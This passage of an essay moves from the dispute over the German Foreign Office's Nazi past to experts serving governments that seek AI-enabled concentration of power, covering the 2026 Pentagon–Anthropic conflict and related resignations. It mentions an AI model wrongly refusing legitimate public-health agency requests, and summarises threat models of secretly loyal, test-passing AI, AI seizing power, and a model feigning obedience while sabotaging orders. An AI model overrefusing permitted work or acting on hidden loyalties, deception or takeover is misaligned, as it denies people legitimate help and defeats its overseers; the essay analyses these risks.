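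Some of the criticism was also careless. Hans Mommsen said the book ignored the published edition of German diplomatic documents, but Frei and Hayes say it cites that edition dozens of times. Evans said it overlooked two books that are in its bibliography.

Brechtken thought the commission had presented old knowledge as a discovery. Browning's study had appeared in 1978, and Hans-Jürgen Döscher had published books on the ministry in 1987 and 1995. In 1954, ten years before Arendt's lecture, Paul Seabury had written that the diplomats who stayed to obstruct Hitler ended up defending and executing "ever greater 'lesser evils'". Frei conceded that anyone who wanted the truth could have known it since the early postwar years. But few Germans had been interested, and Browning's study did not come out in German until 2010.

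Brechtken also blamed the four historians for answering scholarly objections with accusations about their critics' politics. Zimmermann, for example, called the critics a coalition of frustrated historians, former diplomats and guardians of German respectability. Mentel finds Brechtken's account one-sided, because both camps mixed scholarship with politics. Brechtken was deputy director of the institute where Hürter worked. Mentel notes that many critics had reason to hope for a seat on the commission.

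### What remains in dispute

In June 2013 the main opponents met for three days at Tutzing in Bavaria. Michael Mayer, an organiser who had criticised the book, said that the ministry had not been central to the decision to murder Europe's Jews, had not dealt with the SS as an equal and had not decisively driven the murders forward. Nobody contradicted him. The critics accept that the ministry knew of the killings early, helped with deportations in several countries and had very few resisters, and that many of its old staff returned.

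Historians still disagree about how much to blame the career diplomats as a group, and about what their return to the Foreign Office meant. Brechtken complains that the book identifies diplomats who had been Nazis at thirty but does not show what they thought at fifty, when they represented a democracy. West German foreign policy was largely a success, and Browning thinks the old diplomats simply adapted to the new state as they had adapted to Hitler's. If he is right, their good service after 1951 is not evidence that they had secretly opposed the Nazi regime.

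### Archives and courts

Browning had used the postwar trials as sources for his book, but he had not known how much had happened behind the scenes. Weizsäcker's judges heard his witnesses without seeing how his friends had organised the defence. Historians with access to private papers and intelligence files could reconstruct this and compare Kolbe's list with the others. They could also follow hundreds of careers across several decades, which a court trying one man has no reason to do.

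Unlike a historian judging an official's conduct, a court also has to connect him with a particular harm. Herbert Müller, who worked on the Jewish desk, handled an inquiry from the German Red Cross about sending food to the Jews in the Lodz ghetto. He wrote that the planned "Final Solution" did not permit food shipments from abroad. He later became West German ambassador to Portugal. Investigators dropped his case in 1972 because they could not show that anything he had done while he provably knew of the murders had caused a death.

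Courts had one great advantage over the historians because they could hear from the people involved. Weizsäcker's judges, for example, heard testimony about what initials on a draft meant. By 2005 almost all the witnesses were dead, but even in the 1950s witnesses were not always willing to talk. At Rademacher's trial in 1952, the diplomats who had earlier blamed him for the ministry's crimes did all they could to avoid testifying. His lawyer hinted that he had been led to expect that the travel claim might stay out of evidence if Rademacher protected others.

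### Later studies of ministries

The Foreign Office was the first German ministry to appoint a commission of this kind. By the end of 2010 five other federal ministries and agencies had followed, and by early 2018 there were more than thirty such projects, according to Mentel. A ministry that does not commission one now has to explain why. Mentel worries that, as these projects have multiplied, historians have not thought enough about the risks of research paid for by the institution it examines.

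The quarrel also changed how later commissions work. Brechtken observes that they have taken care to present their research for discussion while it is still under way, as the historians studying the justice ministry did. No later study up to 2018 set off a comparable dispute, probably because the public was no longer surprised that officials had taken part in Nazi crimes. Since 2014, Conze and Wolfgang Schultheiß, a retired diplomat who wrote a critical commentary on the book, have discussed it with each new class of trainee diplomats at the Foreign Office.

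## Experts asked to serve a government seeking power through AI

The trainee diplomats who discuss Weizsäcker each year work for a state that still needs people to write its letters. Hitler's state needed them too, and the Nuremberg judges held his helpers responsible partly because he could not have gone to war alone. If software could do the work of officials, a leader or small group might use it to gain or keep power without the consent and cooperation that rulers have needed before, which is called AI-enabled concentration of power. Engineers and scientists who agreed to help such a government would be building systems to replace officials like Weizsäcker.

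### How AI could replace officials

People trying to seize power illegally have usually needed soldiers to obey them and officials to keep the country running afterwards. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could remove this need.

A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally, perhaps one department at a time, until hardly anyone was left who could refuse an illegal order. Someone at an AI company could secretly make a system loyal to them, so that it passed its safety tests and served its users normally until that person needed it. If the company then used the system to build its successors, they might inherit the loyalty. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves. They would have the equivalent of a huge expert staff for planning, hacking and weapons design, and nobody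 outside the group would know what the systems could do.

A government's need for cooperation has sometimes protected people. In 1942, the Germans left deportation trains unused to avoid losing the help of the French police. They might have cared less about that help if they had had software that could find people and plan arrests.

Officials have rarely restrained authoritarian rulers from within. Most of Germany's civil servants did what Hitler wanted, so he would have gained little by replacing them with machines. AI is also much better at paperwork than at making arrests, and a ruler will need human police and soldiers until robots can do their jobs. He might need fewer of them, though, and could pick the most loyal.

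A would-be dictator also has reason to be wary of AI. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one reader argued that such a leader would have to trust AI systems to seize power for him and could not easily use people to control them. If the systems had goals of their own, they could take power themselves. The risk might deter a sensible leader, but it would not protect anyone from a reckless one.

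### The five premises for an engineer

Suppose a government that is weakening its courts offers a job to an evaluator, someone who tests AI models for faults and dangerous abilities. She dislikes the government but thinks she could do some good. The five premises of the argument for staying apply to her too.

An expert's influence will depend largely on whether her post carries a formal right to object. If no system can go into use without her signature, she can refuse to sign, and there will be a record of whether she did. If she only writes advisory reports, her superiors can ignore them, and she may start holding back objections to preserve her influence for a later dispute, as Thomson's colleagues did over Vietnam. Weizsäcker's "no objection" was a crime because his office had a duty to advise and the SS had asked for its view. Before accepting the post, she should find out who would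 be required to ask for her view.

Few people can do this work well, so the government might struggle to replace an expert who refuses. That is a reason for her to accept if she would mostly restrain the programme, but to refuse if she would mostly help it work. Her replacement might be a contractor, or an AI system that does most of the testing, so she should try to find out which is likely rather than assume that someone ruthless would take the job.

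The balance and exit premises are harder to satisfy for software than for most older official work, because software keeps running after its author leaves. The closest precedent is probably the Dutch card index, which the Germans could have kept using no matter what Jacobus Lentz came to think of it. A surveillance system can also find new people every year, and a later government can use it for other purposes. If the evaluator resigned, she would withdraw only her future work. If the project is secret, she may not learn that its purpose has changed.

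### Three months' delay and ten years of use

An expert's technical help can outweigh the restraint she provides. In a hypothetical case, an adviser joins a project that identifies a government's critics from their messages and movements. She insists on legal reviews, which delay the launch by three months, but she also repairs the system's faults, and it then runs reliably for ten years. It leads to the arrest of 300 critics a month, compared with the 200 it would have led to without her.

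Her delay prevents 3 × 200 = 600 arrests, but her repairs add 100 × 120 = 12,000. Six months after the launch, the added arrests equal the number she prevented. She would have had to delay the system by five years to break even over the ten years. Resigning on launch day would not change these figures.

They do change with what would have happened if she had never joined:

| Without the adviser | Arrests her delay prevents | Arrests her repairs add | Net result |
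|---|---|---|---|
| The system stays faulty | 600 | 12,000 | 11,400 more arrests |
| Someone repairs it a year after her launch date | 600 | 1,200 | 600 more arrests |
| Someone repairs it six months after her launch date | 600 | 600 | No difference |
| Someone builds it just as well from the start | 900 | 0 | 900 fewer arrests |

She could reply that faulty systems also pick out the wrong people. If the faulty version led to the arrest of 150 bystanders a month and hers to 20, hers would cause fewer arrests in total, 320 a month instead of 350. But the government would be better at targeting its critics, and would make fewer of the embarrassing mistakes that might turn the public against it.

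A three-month delay can also matter more than this calculation shows, because it might stop the system altogether if an election or a court ruling came during that time.

### The case for serving

A government without its own experts has to believe what AI companies tell it. Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned from Google DeepMind over a military contract, gives an example in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026). He worries that secure military data centres will have nobody trained to check a model's chain of thought (the text in which it works through a problem) for signs of deception. He hopes the armed forces will learn to do this, but they probably can't unless some people who share his worry go to work for them.

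Experts inside a government may also learn of a dangerous plan in time to stop it, as Georg Duckwitz did in Copenhagen. In a country with working institutions, an official can take a warning to an inspector or a parliamentary committee without breaking the law.

Good work can last, just as harmful work can. If an engineer gets a rule adopted requiring a warrant for every search, and builds the system to record each one, judges can still enforce the rule after she leaves. If everyone who cares about such rules stays away, people who don't care will write them. AI specialists are scarce enough that a few dozen refusals could change the character of an office.

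These reasons are strongest while a government still accepts limits on its power. They are much weaker for someone whose job would be to build the means of removing those limits, just as Arthur Nebe's help to the plotters could not justify his commanding a killing unit.

### Where the comparison with Nazi Germany stops

Most experts who work for a government are in a very different position from Weizsäcker's. Hitler ended parliamentary government within months of taking office, and by 1942 some of his diplomats were handling the paperwork of mass murder. Someone who works for an elected government can usually resign safely, consult a lawyer and see courts overrule her ministry. Most government jobs don't call for a comparison with any dictatorship, and for many posts in authoritarian states, Franco's economists are a closer comparison than Weizsäcker.

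The Nazi comparison can make an ordinary contract dispute look like complicity in genocide. It can also make serious abuses look tolerable, because almost nothing is as bad as the Holocaust. The comparison also relies on hindsight, while an engineer deciding now can't know whether the next election will reverse a new surveillance power, or whether there will be a fair election at all.

An expert can use this history to work out what to ask about a post, but not whether her own government is trying to concentrate power. The American disputes of 2026 do not settle that question for the United States either, but they show what happened when a company and its competitors' employees tried to limit the government's use of AI.

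### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has supplied American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its terms for the military always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads what the administration calls the Department of War, ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

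The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out Anthropic's reasons. The company thought that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous killing reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

The department's main reason was that a private company should not have a veto over lawful military operations. Its under secretary Emil Michael also argued that Anthropic could change the model's behaviour. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), he said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad, which raised concerns that the company might make its software stop working. Anthropic had told the department that it did not object to that use.

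On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use an emergency law to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own deal with the Pentagon the same day.

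Two courts then reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August the California judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She found no evidence that the company could alter or shut down a model once the military had it. She also noted that on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Anthropic's chief executive that they were "very close" to a contract. But she accepted that the department could choose any supplier it liked.

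On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a broader 2018 law. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority as holding that the definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". Even without a hidden switch, Anthropic shaped how each new version of Claude behaved, and the department would need new versions. The majority also found that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law covered deceptive sabotage, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that the next supplier would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

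On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

Anthropic had worked for the military under limits it stated at the start, and it kept to them when that became expensive. But its refusal to drop them did not keep AI from the Pentagon. Hegseth had told Anthropic's executives that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and the OpenAI deal confirmed this.

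The limits were also weaker than they sound. They existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither see how the department used Claude nor prevent a forbidden use. This gave the department less reason to fear sabotage, but Anthropic might never have learned that someone had violated the limits.

### Resignations at OpenAI and Google

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned in early March. Oreskovic (2026) quotes her as saying that AI had an important role in national security. She objected that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" had deserved more deliberation. OpenAI replied that its contract contained the same red lines Anthropic had demanded, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's hardware and robotics chief quits over military deal* (2026). Futurism reported that OpenAI's chief executive,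 Sam Altman, admitted the deal had been "rushed". More than 1,000 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google signed an open letter asking their companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands.

At Google, Turner spent about two months trying to prevent a similar contract. He focused on Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, who had pledged in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition to Dean, and Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. The *New York Times* reported that the Google signatures made some officials warier of relying on the company. Senior managers kept telling Turner that Google would never accept an "all lawful use" deal. He sent Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it, but they never gave him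 their assessment.

Google signed a contract on military use of its AI in late April. Turner says the contract stated only that the military "should not" use the AI for certain purposes, which was not binding. He concludes that a "seat at the table" is worth little if it could not produce one binding term in such a clear case.

This is good evidence against the managers who had assured Turner that Google would not sign, but weaker evidence about what Dean or Hassabis did in private, because Turner only infers from the contract that Dean never threatened to leave. Turner also acknowledges that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review, and that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms and found another supplier.

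René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security, also resigned. According to Business Today's *Management has lost its moral compass* (2026), he was a pacifist and complained that nobody had debated the deal inside the company. Dean left Google that summer without publicly connecting his departure to the contract. None of these resignations is known to have changed a contract. The German ambassador's resignation in 1933 likewise changed nothing in Berlin.

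### Safeguards for those who serve

An expert who takes a post can do some things to make it more likely that she restrains the government and leaves in time.

The expert should put objections in writing when they arise and send them to whoever makes the decision. Moltke did this in March 1940, and it helped him win. A written objection also prevents her from claiming later that she was privately opposed. If the work is classified, almost nobody may be able to read the objection, so she should check that an inspector or judge has access to the files.

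She should also decide before she starts what would make her leave, because, as Turner points out, a principle is useful only if people commit to it before they are under pressure to abandon it. This limit has to be something she can observe, such as losing access to the record of searches. The Dutch instructions of 1937 set a limit too vague for any single step to cross. The limit also has to be one her employer cannot rewrite. Google listed weapons and surveillance among the uses it would not pursue in 2018, but removed the list in February 2025.

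Someone outside the project should know what the expert's limit is. Turner's proposal to Google would have created witnesses inside the company. A seven-member review body, with two seats for the division that sells cloud services, would have advised on contracts and could have delayed one by at most ten days. Management could have overruled it, but would have had to report doing so to all AI staff once a year. Those witnesses would still have depended on Google for their salaries. A friend or a lawyer would be more independent, though secrecy laws may restrict what the expert can tell them.

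Leaving together is the hardest of these to arrange. Beck failed to persuade the generals to resign with him in 1938, though Norway's Supreme Court judges did resign as a body. Turner doubted that losing 100 ordinary engineers would matter to Google, but thought that losing about ten people who were hard to replace might be enough. Even that group could fall apart, because management could offer some members retention bonuses of perhaps $15 million and nobody would know how committed the others were. His plan therefore depended mainly on one man, Dean. It might help if each member signed a promise to resign that took effect only once enough others had signed. Luban also thought that an official needed allies to justify staying, and she can find out whether she has any by asking colleagues to sign.

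### AI systems that refuse

If AI systems take over officials' work, their refusals could matter more than those of the people they replace. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers and governments to agree on rules against AI helping with coups, and to have outsiders check systems for secret loyalties. Anthropic took a partial step towards this in January 2026, when it published a constitution describing how its model Claude should behave. The company asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed, and to refuse to help with one even if the request comes from Anthropic.

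A model has no pension or family to protect, and if one copy refuses an order, the others probably will too. But this uniformity also means that one successful change to its training could remove the refusal from every copy. A government could also switch to a different model, as the Pentagon did. An illegitimate seizure of power is often hard to distinguish from a lawful emergency measure, especially for a model that is given only a small part of the task. Models already misjudge much easier cases. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem.

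If the appeals court's ruling means that a company can be labeled a supply chain risk for shaping how its model behaves, whatever its motives, then training the model to refuse certain government orders might be enough. Developers who want to sell to governments would then have a reason to leave out such refusals. Legislators could remove that reason by requiring every supplier's models to refuse clearly illegal orders, as soldiers must.

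The refusal would also have to be open. Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to decline a task as a conscientious objector, but not to deceive or sabotage the people it works for. Weizsäcker claimed to have done this to the government he served, and his judges had to search other people's diaries to find out when it was true. A model that pretended to obey while working against its orders would be just as hard to check, and it might be wrong about which orders to resist.
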